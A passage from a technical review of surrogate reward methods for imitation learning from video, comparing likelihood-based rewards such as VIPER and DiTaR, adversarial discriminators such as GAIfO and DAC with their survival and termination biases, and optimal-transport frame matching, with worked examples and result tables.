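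*World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025), a paper on video generation, reports a related tendency that it calls motion collapse. When a ball is at the top of its flight or a horse is about to jump, so many different frames could follow that models which predict pixels directly often put most of their probability on the one in which nothing moves. The paper's model predicts the motion first and then the image given the motion, which produces movement in scenes where direct prediction gives a frozen picture.

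Predicting something more abstract than pixels does not necessarily help. Escontrela and colleagues also tried BYOL, which predicts a learned summary of future frames, and used its negative prediction error as the reward. The agents often ended up in a stationary pose that scored highly. Escontrela and colleagues attribute BYOL's limits to its deterministic design, which cannot represent several possible futures and predicts accurately only a few steps ahead. *PAVXploreRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to improve a world model, found that a reward based on such summaries tended to favour static predictions of high visual quality, and added a penalty for stillness.

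The bias is not universal, however. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tested V-JEPA2-L, a large model that predicts summaries of hidden parts of a video, on 192 videos from the Physion++ physics benchmark. Clips made by repeating a single frame had a higher average error than the original videos. On average, about 84 per cent of a video's windows scored no worse than their frozen versions. Freezing a clip changes its content and history as well as its motion, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of movement. It does mean that researchers have to check each combination of model and score for the bias.

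One possible correction is to compare each video with frozen versions of itself. *SPAR* (2026), again in video generation, repeats the first and the middle frame of a video to make two static clips, and defines the reward as their average prediction error minus the error on the original video. This removes the advantage of scenes that are easy to predict because of how they look. It does not automatically favour motion, because a completely frozen video scores about 0, which is still higher than the score of any moving video that the model predicts less well than its static clips.

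### Scoreboards, small balls and noisy scenes

A video model's likelihood depends on everything in the frame, including details irrelevant to the task. In the expert videos of Pong, the opponent's score is always zero. Once a learner concedes a point, every later frame contains a digit that never appeared there in the expert videos. Escontrela and colleagues observed that the agent played more erratically as soon as this happened. Masking the scoreboard made the learned policies more stable, but this fix required knowing that the scoreboard was the problem.

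If the grid of codes is too small, the compressed frames can leave out important details such as the ball in Breakout, and no reward computed from them can then depend on where the ball is. A finer grid keeps more detail but needs more computation for long contexts. Sixteen frames take up 1,024 codes on an 8 × 8 grid and 4,096 on a 16 × 16 grid. Shortening the context saves computation but risks myopic behaviour.

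The choice of video model matters too. When Escontrela and colleagues replaced theirs with MaskGIT, which predicts many codes of a frame in parallel, performance fell substantially, to below BYOL's. They suspect that MaskGIT's likelihoods are noisier. MaskGIT also needs up to eight passes through the network to score a frame, which made reward computation about 8 times slower and training overall about 2.5 times slower. A powerful model can also overfit a small set of demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by stopping the video model's training early.

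Randomness causes a subtler problem, because the agent can gain reward by steering towards predictable situations, including ones that are worse for the task. Suppose that in some situation the expert goes left half the time and right half the time, and both are equally good. Either choice lowers the agent's reward by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, even though the agent is doing exactly what the expert does. There is no such penalty in a situation where the expert always does the same thing. Escontrela and colleagues list randomness among VIPER's limitations, whether it comes from the environment or from inconsistent demonstrators.

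### Subtracting the agent's own likelihood

A method from two years before VIPER estimates the missing entropy directly. Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, proposed FORM, the Future Observation Reward Model. It trains one model on the expert's observations and a second on the agent's own, and the reward is the difference between their log-likelihoods:

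r = ln p_expert(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) − ln p_agent(xₜ | xₜ₋₁)

The second term, averaged over the agent's experience, estimates the agent's entropy and has the weight of 1 that the derivation requires. If both models are accurate, maximising the return minimises the divergence between the agent's sequences and the expert's.

In the coin example, an agent that gets heads 90 per cent of the time earns ln(0.6 / 0.9), or about −0.41, for heads and ln(0.4 / 0.1), or about +1.39, for tails. Because tails earn more, the agent produces more of them until it reaches 60 per cent heads, where both outcomes earn 0 and it gains nothing by changing further. The drawback is that the second model has to keep learning as the policy changes, so the reward is no longer frozen.

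Jaegle and colleagues tested FORM on 13 tasks from the same control suite, with 1,000 demonstrations per task. The inputs were physical measurements such as positions and speeds, not images. FORM performed about as well as GAIfO, the discriminator method, when GAIfO used a carefully tuned penalty to keep its discriminator smooth. On Humanoid Run, for instance, FORM scored 691 and GAIfO 683, while on Cheetah Run GAIfO led by 921 to 828.

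The larger difference appeared when they added irrelevant features. They appended a string of random binary digits to every observation and kept it constant throughout each episode. The expert data contained only a limited pool of these strings, but the agent could encounter any of them. With 8 digits, FORM maintained its performance even when the expert data included only 10 of the 256 possible strings, while GAIfO's performance dropped significantly. With 16 digits and a pool of 100 strings, FORM still did well on most tasks, though not on Humanoid Stand, and GAIfO degraded more severely.

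FORM's use of conditional probabilities explains much of this. An unfamiliar string is already present in xₜ₋₁, so the model only has to predict that it stays the same. A discriminator that compares how often expert and agent visit each observation can use the string to distinguish the agent from the expert, and give a low reward whatever the agent does. The same reasoning suggests that FORM would handle a new background behind a robot better than a discriminator would, although these experiments did not include images.

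In FORM, the expert model's log-likelihood can fall towards minus infinity on transitions missing from the demonstrations, and Jaegle and colleagues suspect that this is why moderate regularisation was important. Training the models to predict up to five steps ahead, instead of one, raised the return on Humanoid Run from 266 to 616 in one comparison. They also found that the likelihood a model reached in training was a poor predictor of how well an agent would later imitate with it, so they had to train an agent on an expert model to find out whether the model was any good.

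### Rewarding predictable futures

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, criticised VIPER's likelihoods on other grounds. When they gave VIPER new expert videos that were not in its training set, the reward dropped sharply, although the behaviour was just as good. Their alternative doesn't score the frame that the agent reaches. It looks at the recent frames and measures how varied the model's predictions of the next one are:

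r = −H(p(· | recent frames)) = E_p[ln p(predicted frame | recent frames)]

The underlying model is a diffusion model, which generates a frame by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Its predictions should be similar to one another when the recent frames come from an expert, and vary more when they show unfamiliar behaviour. Huang and colleagues checked this with SSIM, a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The average similarity was 0.941 for predictions that followed expert behaviour and 0.829 for predictions that followed random behaviour.

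This is the entropy of the model's predictions, and the agent earns more when it is low. The entropy in VIPER's derivation is that of the agent's own behaviour, which should be high to match the variety of the expert's. In the coin example, heads and tails now earn the same, about −0.67, so the agent has no incentive to produce heads every time. But it still has an incentive to seek out predictable situations, because if it could swap the coin for one that lands heads 99 per cent of the time, its reward would rise to about −0.06.

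The full reward also includes an RND bonus and the environment's own reward of 1 for success. Huang and colleagues standardised the entropy term on the expert videos, then usually gave it a weight of 0.05 and the RND bonus a weight of 0.95. These weights are not shares of the total, because the terms have different scales. Unlike in the original VIPER, the agent receives some of the true reward during training. Without this environment reward, performance fell dramatically in most of the tasks they tried.

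Diffusion Reward improved on the best competing method by 38 per cent on seven tasks from MetaWorld, a simulated robot-arm benchmark, and by 35 per cent on three tasks from Adroit, which uses a simulated hand. Every method had access to the success reward. VIPER did worse than the RND bonus alone, possibly because its log-likelihoods varied so much in scale that they outweighed the bonus, and standardising them helped. Huang and colleagues also tested both kinds of reward with both kinds of video model, and found that the entropy reward and the diffusion model each contributed to the improvement.

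Some of that improvement may have come from randomness. Diffusion Reward estimates the entropy from a single generated sample, so the same recent frames can get different rewards at different times. Removing the sampling noise made performance worse, and the researchers concluded that the noise had helped the agent explore. More context did not help here either. Performance declined slightly when the model used four or eight earlier frames instead of one or two, perhaps because it overfitted the expert's sequences.

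A predictable future also does not guarantee progress towards the goal. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent trained with Diffusion Reward that grasped a puck and moved it away from the target.

### Scoring the change that matters

Two methods from 2026 score the agent's movement more directly. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, argue that likelihood and uncertainty mainly evaluate the video generator, whereas a policy needs feedback on the motion the robot actually made. Their model learns from successful demonstrations to predict how a compressed representation of the scene should change over a short period, and then compares this prediction with the actual change:

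score = direction × size − 0.3 × (1 − size)

Direction is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Size is the length of the shorter change divided by that of the longer. A perfect match scores 1. A movement in the right direction but half the right size scores 0.35. Standing still when the demonstrations show movement scores about −0.3, whereas under VIPER it might have received close to the maximum reward.

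*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced DiTaR, which is also designed to remove irrelevant parts of the picture before scoring anything. It learns to do this in two stages, starting from short video clips that an existing network has compressed.

In the first stage, an encoder compresses each clip into a small code, and a decoder reconstructs the end of the clip from its beginning, the code and a written instruction such as "press the button". Because the instruction already describes the task, the code mainly holds other information, such as details of appearance. In the second stage, the researchers freeze both networks and remove the instruction from the decoder's input. A new encoder has to supply the missing information from the video alone, and DiTaR treats its output as relevant to the task. The training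 doesn't guarantee that the two encoders fully separate task information from everything else, so the separation needs testing.

A further model then predicts this task-relevant code from the preceding frames and the instruction. If e is its average squared error, the compatibility score is φ = exp(−e), and the reward is the change in that score over four steps:

r = φₜ − φₜ₋₄

An agent whose score stays constant gets nothing from this reward, however high the score is. Without discounting, nearly all the terms cancel over an episode, leaving the last four scores minus the first four. The reward therefore resembles potential-based shaping, and another reward largely determines which policy is best. In DiTaR, that other reward is the environment's sparse success signal, and Li and colleagues also add an RND bonus.

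Li and colleagues tested the bias towards stillness directly by inserting duplicate frames into expert videos, so that every image still came from an expert but the action kept stalling. VIPER's reward rose by 7.0 per cent on videos from the Bridge robot dataset and by 5.3 per cent on their other real-robot videos, while DiTaR's fell by 21.1 and 26.4 per cent respectively. DiTaR was also less sensitive to changes of camera angle and lighting. Turning the camera by 8 degrees in MetaWorld changed its reward by 28 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for VIPER. On the real-robot videos, however, VIPER's reward dropped further than DiTaR's when the researchers shuffled neighbouring frames, shifted frames slightly in time or shuffled whole segments.

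Li and colleagues trained policies on 12 tasks from MetaWorld and 4 from ManiSkill, another simulated benchmark. Every agent used the same learning algorithm, exploration bonus and sparse task reward, and only the added video reward differed. ReWiND, one of the alternative video rewards, estimates how far the task has progressed.

| Added video reward | MetaWorld success | ManiSkill success |
|---|---|---|
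| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% |

Both VIPER and Diffusion Reward made the agent perform worse than it did with no video reward. A misleading surrogate can evidently hurt performance even when the agent also receives the true reward for success.

The sizes of the gaps call for some caution. Diffusion Reward was the best method in its own paper, which used a different selection of MetaWorld tasks. Li and colleagues used the same weights for every learned reward on each task, which may not have suited every method. DiTaR's training videos were also far more varied. About 95 per cent of them came from large collections of real-robot recordings, whereas the competing models were trained only on expert videos of the benchmark tasks.

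An ablation better isolates the contribution of the task-relevant code. When Li and colleagues replaced the task-relevant code with an ordinary compressed code and kept the reward formula, the success rate on MetaWorld fell from 94.3 to 67.2 per cent, close to ReWiND's level. Using φ itself as the reward, instead of its change over time, slowed learning on several tasks but made little difference on another.

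Li and colleagues also compared the rewards on a real robot arm, using 150 recorded demonstrations of three tabletop tasks. Each method assigned rewards to the same recordings, and a separate policy learned from each set of labelled recordings without further practice. In ten trials per task, the DiTaR policy succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time, against 43.3 per cent for ReWiND, 26.7 per cent for Diffusion Reward and 16.7 per cent for VIPER. In the simulated tasks, DiTaR still depended on the sparse task reward. Li and colleagues leave the harder problem of learning from video alone to future work, but VIPER's original experiments had already attempted it. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method would do better without any true reward.

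## Rewards from a discriminator that separates expert from agent

Unlike VIPER's fixed reward function, a discriminator's reward function changes as the agent trains, because the discriminator learns from the agent's attempts as well as the expert's videos. Researchers call this adversarial imitation because the discriminator trains to tell the two apart, while the policy trains to make that harder.

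Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, introduced GAIfO, the version for demonstrations without actions. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record each pair of successive states (s, s′).
2. Train the discriminator D(s, s′) to output 1 for pairs from the demonstrations and 0 for pairs from the agent.
3. Convert D into a reward for each of the agent's pairs.
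4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward, then return to step 1.

(The original paper labels the expert 0 and the agent 1, so its reward of −log D is −log(1 − D) here.)

When the pendulum swing-up demonstrations contained physical measurements, GAIfO performed as well as the expert. Inferring the expert's actions and cloning them did poorly, possibly because one wrong push drops the pendulum. When the demonstrations were videos, the discriminator received three successive frames. GAIfO then fell short of the expert but matched an agent trained from images on the true reward. Torabi and colleagues suggest that the images limited performance in these tasks because they show only part of the state.

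The method needs a lot of interaction with the environment. Burnwal and colleagues name its reliance on fresh samples from the current policy as a main limitation, and GAIL, a related method, can take 25 million steps to converge. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reduced the interaction needed about tenfold on average by keeping old transitions in a replay buffer. Its method, DAC, recalculates the reward with the latest discriminator each time it reuses a transition.

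### Turning a probability into a reward

Three formulas are commonly used to turn D into a reward. GAIL's original form, −ln(1 − D), is always positive, and ln D is always negative. Their sum, ln D − ln(1 − D), can have either sign and comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL).

| D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
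| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

The positive form is still in use. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) describes GAIfO with this reward and adapts the method to learners whose bodies differ from the expert's.

If the discriminator trains perfectly on equal amounts of data from each source, its output is

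D(s, s′) = p_expert(s, s′) / [p_expert(s, s′) + p_agent(s, s′)]

and the signed form becomes ln p_expert(s, s′) − ln p_agent(s, s′). This is close to FORM's reward, except that the discriminator's version also includes how often each of them visits s in the first place.

*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that D is 0.5 everywhere once the agent matches the expert. All three rewards are then constant and give the policy no direction. Training can sensibly stop there, but the constant rewards also make the final discriminator useless for training a new agent from scratch.

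A discriminator that is too strong also fails to guide the agent. Raw images from the expert and the agent almost never coincide, so a perfect discriminator could output 0 for everything the agent does, and a near-success would score no better than random movement. In practice D might vary between 0.001 and 0.01. The positive form then gives almost the same reward for every transition, while ln D gives every step a reward between −6.9 and −4.6.

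Researchers therefore weaken the discriminator, often with a *gradient penalty*, which discourages its output from changing too sharply as the input changes. In tests by Jaegle and colleagues, GAIfO scored 4.9 on Humanoid Stand without the penalty and 856 with it, but about 950 on Walker Run either way. Without the penalty, giving the discriminator two frames instead of one reduced the score on Cheetah Run from 608 to 5.5, perhaps because the extra frame made the expert and agent easier to tell apart.

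Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found similar results in a much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, in which they trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices. Explicit regularisation mattered only on harder tasks such as Humanoid, where standard techniques like dropout often worked as well as specialised ones. The best learning rate for the discriminator could be 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. Hiding the expert's actions from the discriminator reduced performance only slightly, which is encouraging for learning from video.

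### When the sign of the reward decides the behaviour

The choice of formula matters most when the agent's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and an episode ends when the agent completes the task. With the positive form, an agent that loiters forever at D = 0.3 earns 35.7, while one that finishes in 10 steps at D = 0.9 earns 22.0. Because of this *survival bias*, the agent does better by never finishing, even though the discriminator correctly rates loitering as unlike the expert.

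The negative form has the opposite problem, *termination bias*. Suppose the task is to keep walking and a fall ends the episode. Falling immediately at D = 0.1 gives a total reward of −2.3, while 100 expert-like steps at D = 0.9 give −6.7, so the agent earns more reward by falling.

| Behaviour | −ln(1 − D) | ln D | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loiter forever, D = 0.3 | 35.7 | −120.4 | −84.7 |
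| Finish in 10 steps, D = 0.9 | 22.0 | −1.0 | 21.0 |
| Fall at once, D = 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| Walk for 100 steps, D = 0.9 | 146.0 | −6.7 | 139.3 |

Even a perfect discriminator does not prevent survival bias. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from A to B to the goal, while the agent goes from A to B, back to A, and then to B and the goal. The ideal discriminator output D is 0.5 for moving from A to B, two thirds for moving from B to the goal, and 0 for moving back from B to A. Under the positive form of the reward, the agent earns more for the detour (2.44) than for the direct route (1.78).

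The bias can also make an uninformative reward look good. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5 on Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop without falling. Every step earned a reward of 0.69 whatever the robot did, and the method used no demonstrations. The agent still reached a true return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and more than that of behavioural cloning. A good score on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the expert.

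Kostrikov and colleagues traced both biases to what happens after an episode ends. In theory, the agent then enters an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave. Most programs stop counting rewards at that point, which is equivalent to giving the absorbing state a reward of 0. That is the worst reward available if all others are positive, so the agent avoids ending the episode, and the best if all others are negative, so the agent tries to end it early. AIRL has the same problem. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that AIRL cannot learn a reward for the absorbing state because it leaves that state out of its training data.

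DAC's repair is to add the absorbing state to the recorded episodes of both expert and agent, with an extra input that marks it. The discriminator then scores it like any other state, and the return from the last real step becomes

r(last step) + γ × r(absorbing state) / (1 − γ)

In the loitering example, suppose D is 0.5 in the absorbing state. Under the positive form, finishing then adds another 62.7 to the return, for a total of 84.7, compared with 35.7 for loitering. In the walking example, the expert never falls, so D in the absorbing state should be low. If it is 0.1, falling at once gives a return of -230 under ln D, compared with -10.5 for walking like the expert forever.

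Kostrikov and colleagues tested the repair on two simulated robot-arm tasks, reaching a block and pushing one block next to another. With 600 human demonstrations and the positive reward, the agent failed completely without the repair, whereas DAC learned quickly. They also found that AIRL's signed reward needed the repair to keep the agent from ending episodes too early.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, argue that the signed reward is enough by itself to make finishing better than looping for any discount factor γ. They assume a discriminator that gives +R for every expert action and −R for every other action. An agent that loops must keep taking non-expert actions, and those penalties cancel what it gains. If non-expert actions earned 0 instead, looping would be better whenever γ was above about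 0.62.

They also object that DAC uses the same absorbing state for every kind of episode ending. In GoToDoor, one of their grid tasks, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only opening the red door counts as success. The table gives success rates for this task and four others.

| Task | Positive | Negative | Signed | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (one ending) | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
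| DoorKey (one ending) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| GoToDoor (several endings) | 0% | 93% | 97% | 26% |
| RedBlueDoors (several endings) | 0% | 83% | 91% | 70% |
| DistShift (several endings) | 0% | 85% | 97% | 76% |

DAC's 26 per cent on GoToDoor is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random, which supports the objection. A large reward in the absorbing state can outweigh the single step in which the agent chooses the wrong door.

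The two papers agree more than this comparison suggests, since DAC's published algorithm already uses the signed reward, but they disagree about whether it still needs a learned reward for the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained agent is easy to recognise, so D is below 0.5 almost everywhere early in training. Nearly every step then has a negative reward, and the agent gets a higher return by ending the episode early. Assuming that rewards are exactly +R or −R excludes this stage, as well as any discriminator that scores the agent slightly too high. Loitering at D = 0.6 earns 40.5 under the signed reward, almost twice the 21.0 for finishing.

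Jena and colleagues tested only tasks in which the agent has to finish something, with three training runs per method. Orsini and colleagues included five tasks in which longer episodes usually mean better behaviour. On those tasks, the positive form did much better than the other forms without the absorbing state, but not with it, which suggests that much of its advantage came from its bias. The signed form therefore does not remove the bias in general. However, those five tasks end early only through failure, so they do not address the objection about several kinds of ending.

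Neither bias affects the cart-pole swing-up in *dm_control*. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount.

### Telling the two apart by the wrong features

Training a discriminator to separate expert from agent doesn't distinguish differences that matter for the task from those that don't. If the expert's videos have brighter lighting, another background or a different starting arrangement of objects, the discriminator can use any of these to identify the expert, and the agent may be unable to change them. The problem gets worse as the agent improves. At first its clumsy movements are enough to identify it, but once it moves like the expert, only the irrelevant differences are left.

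Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to lift a red cube. The discriminator compared single observations, including camera images, and did not need the expert's actions. The true reward was 1 for each step with the task solved, up to 200 per episode, and they used it only for evaluation. They then added two blocks that were irrelevant to the task.

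| Method | Cube alone | Two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 30 |
| TRAIL | about 155 | about 180 |

GAIL's discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. GAIL did much better when the researchers started the agent's training episodes from those same positions, so that the discriminator could no longer use them to tell expert from agent. The researchers also ran the discriminators on 25 new expert demonstrations. GAIL's discriminator scored them below 0.5, as if they came from the agent, while TRAIL's scored them much like the demonstrations it had trained on. This check requires some held-out demonstrations but not the true reward.

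The proposed method, TRAIL, tests the discriminator on the first ten frames of each episode, before anything relevant to the task has happened. If the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, it must be using irrelevant features, so TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training objective on these frames until it can no longer tell the expert's from the agent's. Ordinary regularisation cannot selectively suppress irrelevant features while preserving the information the discriminator still needs, such as the position of the red cube.

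Both methods in the table also use *early stopping*, which ends an agent's episode once the discriminator has rated it highly for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful frames rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator continues to associate success with the expert. Random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness, were also essential; without them, TRAIL scored only about 10 with the extra blocks.

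To simulate a completely misled discriminator, Żołna and colleagues gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0. The agent could still learn a little, because its replay buffer contained the demonstrations. It earned about half of TRAIL's score with the cube alone and a score of less than 5 with the extra blocks.

Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL) also trained the same kind of agent on the true reward. That agent solved only one of four tasks, while TRAIL reached expert level on all four, so the true-reward agent's score was not an upper limit for TRAIL. The true reward gave no feedback until the agent succeeded, whereas the discriminator could reward partial progress.

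TRAIL depends on the designer choosing frames in which only irrelevant features differ. Early frames would not help with the scoreboard in Pong, because it looks the same in the expert's and agent's recordings until the agent concedes a point. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead looks for features that separate expert from agent consistently across different settings. This requires either varied demonstrations or agent data from several stages of training.

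### Adversarial rewards with world models

Adversarial imitation has recently become practical on real robots with the help of world models. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) introduce MPAIL2, which learned to pick up and place a block in under 40 minutes. It used no pretrained parts and learned from ten demonstrations that did not include action labels.

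MPAIL2 compresses each observation into a code and learns a world model that predicts the next code from the current one and the robot's action. It trains a reward network, with a gradient penalty, to score pairs of successive codes from the demonstrations higher than pairs from the robot's own past experience. The network outputs an unbounded score rather than a probability. Before each action, a planner simulates several hundred sequences of seven actions in the world model, adds up the predicted rewards and an estimate of later rewards for each, and favours the sequences with the highest totals.

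Han and colleagues compared MPAIL2 with a version without the planner and with DAC, which has neither planner nor world model. They also tested two methods that had more information. Diffusion Policy clones the expert's actions, and RLPD is a reinforcement learning method that received those actions and a reward, either from a hand-written formula or from a person labelling progress. The table gives success rates for the best saved version of each policy, with the final version's rate in brackets where it differed noticeably.

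| Method | Push block | Pick and place | Mug on plate | Push block, video only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2 | 100% (62%) | 82% (68%) | 55% (35%) | 63% (59%) |
| Without planner | 64% (34%) | 16% | 4% (2%) | 29% (26%) |
| DAC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 94% | 12% | 34% | 26% |
| RLPD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for RLPD do not show that a learned reward is better than a true one. RLPD had no world model or planner, and the researchers limited every method to a small amount of practice. When they gave RLPD exact positions instead of images in a simulated pushing task, only MPAIL2 did better. These comparisons don't include MPAIL2 trained on the true reward, which would be needed to find how well it could perform with that reward.

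The researchers also chose the best versions using success labels, which the learner lacks. Without these labels, a user would probably have to take the final version, which had a 62 per cent success rate on the pushing task, compared with 100 per cent for the best version.

Han and colleagues attribute some of the decline late in training to the planner's search rather than to the learned reward. In a simulated pushing task, the planner's success rate fell from 70 per cent at iteration 200 to 34 per cent at iteration 500, while the policy's success rate without the planner rose from 36 to 63 per cent. The learned reward agreed with the true return about as well as before.

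When the reward and value losses also helped to train the encoder, the codes for the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point for part of training in four of five runs, and the reward network could no longer distinguish expert from agent. The average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100. Training the encoder without these losses prevented the collapse.

On the real pushing task, episodes that ended with the block closer to the goal received higher learned rewards. But untrained reward networks with random weights produced correlations of similar strength, though sometimes in the wrong direction. Training reliably corrected the direction, but because untrained networks could match the strength, a strong correlation alone was not evidence that the network had learned to track progress.

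MPAIL2 did poorly on Hopper. Han and colleagues suspect that this was because falls ended episodes early, so the world model had no experience of what would have followed.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation*, avoid training a discriminator. Their reward, CDRED, estimates separately how common a transition is in the expert's data and in the agent's, and is roughly

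ζ ln p_expert − (1 − ζ) ln p_agent

where ζ sets the balance. At ζ = 0.5 this is half of what the signed form gives with a perfect discriminator. To estimate the densities, CDRED applies the idea behind VIPER's RND bonus twice, with one network trained on the expert's data and another on the agent's. The densities cover states and actions, so the demonstrations have to include actions and the method is not imitation from observation in the strict sense.

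The agent first trains in simulation for a million steps, using this reward and a world model. The researchers then adapt the policy to a real robot by cloning 15 or 30 real demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, ten on each of four real tasks. The comparison methods went through the same two stages. SQIL, which rewards expert data with 1 and everything else with 0, succeeded 15 times; IQ-MPC, an adversarial method with a world model, succeeded 11 times; and GAIL succeeded 6 times. The best cloning baseline, which trained only on the real demonstrations, succeeded 13 times.

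CDRED seems to outperform IQ-MPC mainly in transfer. In a simulated pushing task, IQ-MPC succeeded 92 per cent of the time and CDRED 93 per cent. After the researchers introduced errors in the estimated object positions and adjusted both policies with new demonstrations, IQ-MPC dropped to 58 per cent and CDRED only to 92. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to CDRED's smoother reward, but the two methods differ in other ways, and no experiment changed the reward alone. The real demonstrations may also have favoured CDRED, because the researchers made them by correcting runs of their own pretrained model. They did not compare CDRED with the same learner trained on the true reward, although they used ordinary reinforcement learning to produce the simulated experts.

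## Rewards from distance to the demonstration and from task progress

A surrogate reward can also be based on the distance between the agent's recording and the expert's. An existing image network turns each frame into an *embedding*, a list of numbers describing what the frame shows, and the agent gets a higher reward when its embeddings are closer to the expert's. This method doesn't require training a classifier alongside the agent, but it is hard to decide which expert frame to compare with each of the agent's frames.

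### Matching the frames of two recordings

Optimal transport makes this choice for the whole episode at once. Suppose both recordings have T frames, and let c(i, j) be the distance between the agent's frame i and the expert's frame j. A *transport plan* μ pairs the frames, possibly splitting one frame between several partners. Each frame has a total weight of 1/T, so every expert frame has to get a partner. The best plan, μ*, minimises the total distance, and the agent's reward at frame i is its share of that distance with a minus sign:

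rᵢ = −Σⱼ μ*(i, j) × c(i, j)

The plan needs the complete episode, so the program can compute rewards only at the end. The same frame can also receive different rewards depending on what the agent did at other times.

*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2026) tests how much of the method above is necessary by comparing it with two simpler rules. Min-Dist compares each of the agent's frames with the nearest expert frame, regardless of when that frame occurred. Seg-Match divides the expert's recording into consecutive segments, one for each of the agent's frames, and searches only the corresponding segment for the nearest frame. If the recordings are the same length, it compares each of the agent's frames with the expert frame at the same position.

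Suppose an expert moves a cart from position 0 to position 4, one unit per frame. The table gives the total distance for three agents, leaving out the constant 1/T. A lower total is better.

| Agent's positions | Min-Dist | Optimal transport | Seg-Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Min-Dist gives a perfect score to an agent that never leaves the start. Optimal transport penalises this agent because it must also match the expert's later frames, but it gives the same score to the right path and the same path in reverse. TemporalOT, an earlier method that Dong and colleagues included, addresses this by matching only frames that occur at similar times.

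The first group of experiments used 23 sets of stored recordings, with one expert demonstration for each, and the learner could not practise. In the second group, a simulated robot arm practised nine MetaWorld tasks with two demonstrations and only the surrogate reward. The averages below come from the published results.

| Rule | Stored data (normalised score) | Practice (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
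| Min-Dist | 52.7 | 0% |
| Optimal transport | 51.5 | 43.5% |
| Seg-Match | 53.3 | 45.9% |
| Seg-Match, smoothed over time | not tested | 48.8% |
| TemporalOT | 53.0 | 50.0% |

With stored data, the four rules scored almost the same, and the true reward averaged only slightly higher, at 54.2. With a stronger learning algorithm, the rules differed even less, but all four scored about 5 per cent below the true reward on the nine walking and running datasets.

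Min-Dist failed on every task when the agent practised. Dong and colleagues explain that it gives high rewards to frames that resemble some expert frame but belong to the wrong stage of the task, such as the starting position. This flaw probably doesn't show with stored data because the recordings already contain plenty of movement and the learner stays close to them. They conclude that respecting the order of events is essential when the agent practises. Their results suggest a slightly weaker conclusion, since optimal transport ignores order and still succeeded 43.5 per cent of the time. Much of Min-Dist's failure may come from never requiring the agent to match the expert's later frames.

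With stored data, the order of frames mattered more when there were more demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 20, Min-Dist and optimal transport got worse, while the two rules that respect order maintained their performance. Extra demonstrations add more frames that look similar but come from different stages of the task.

But matching by time assumes that the agent moves at roughly the expert's speed from a similar starting point. In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) varied the starting positions of the robot and the objects. TemporalOT then did no better than ordinary optimal transport, and its success rate fell to nearly zero when the agent's path differed from the demonstrations.

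### DITTO: distance inside a world model

DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues (2023), in *DITTO*, use one world model both as the source of the reward and as the practice ground. The model compresses recent observations and actions into a code, z. Training starts from a moment in an expert recording. The agent then acts inside the world model for a fixed number of steps, and at each step the reward compares its code with the expert's code for the same step:

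r = (z_expert · z_agent) / max(‖z_expert‖, ‖z_agent‖)²

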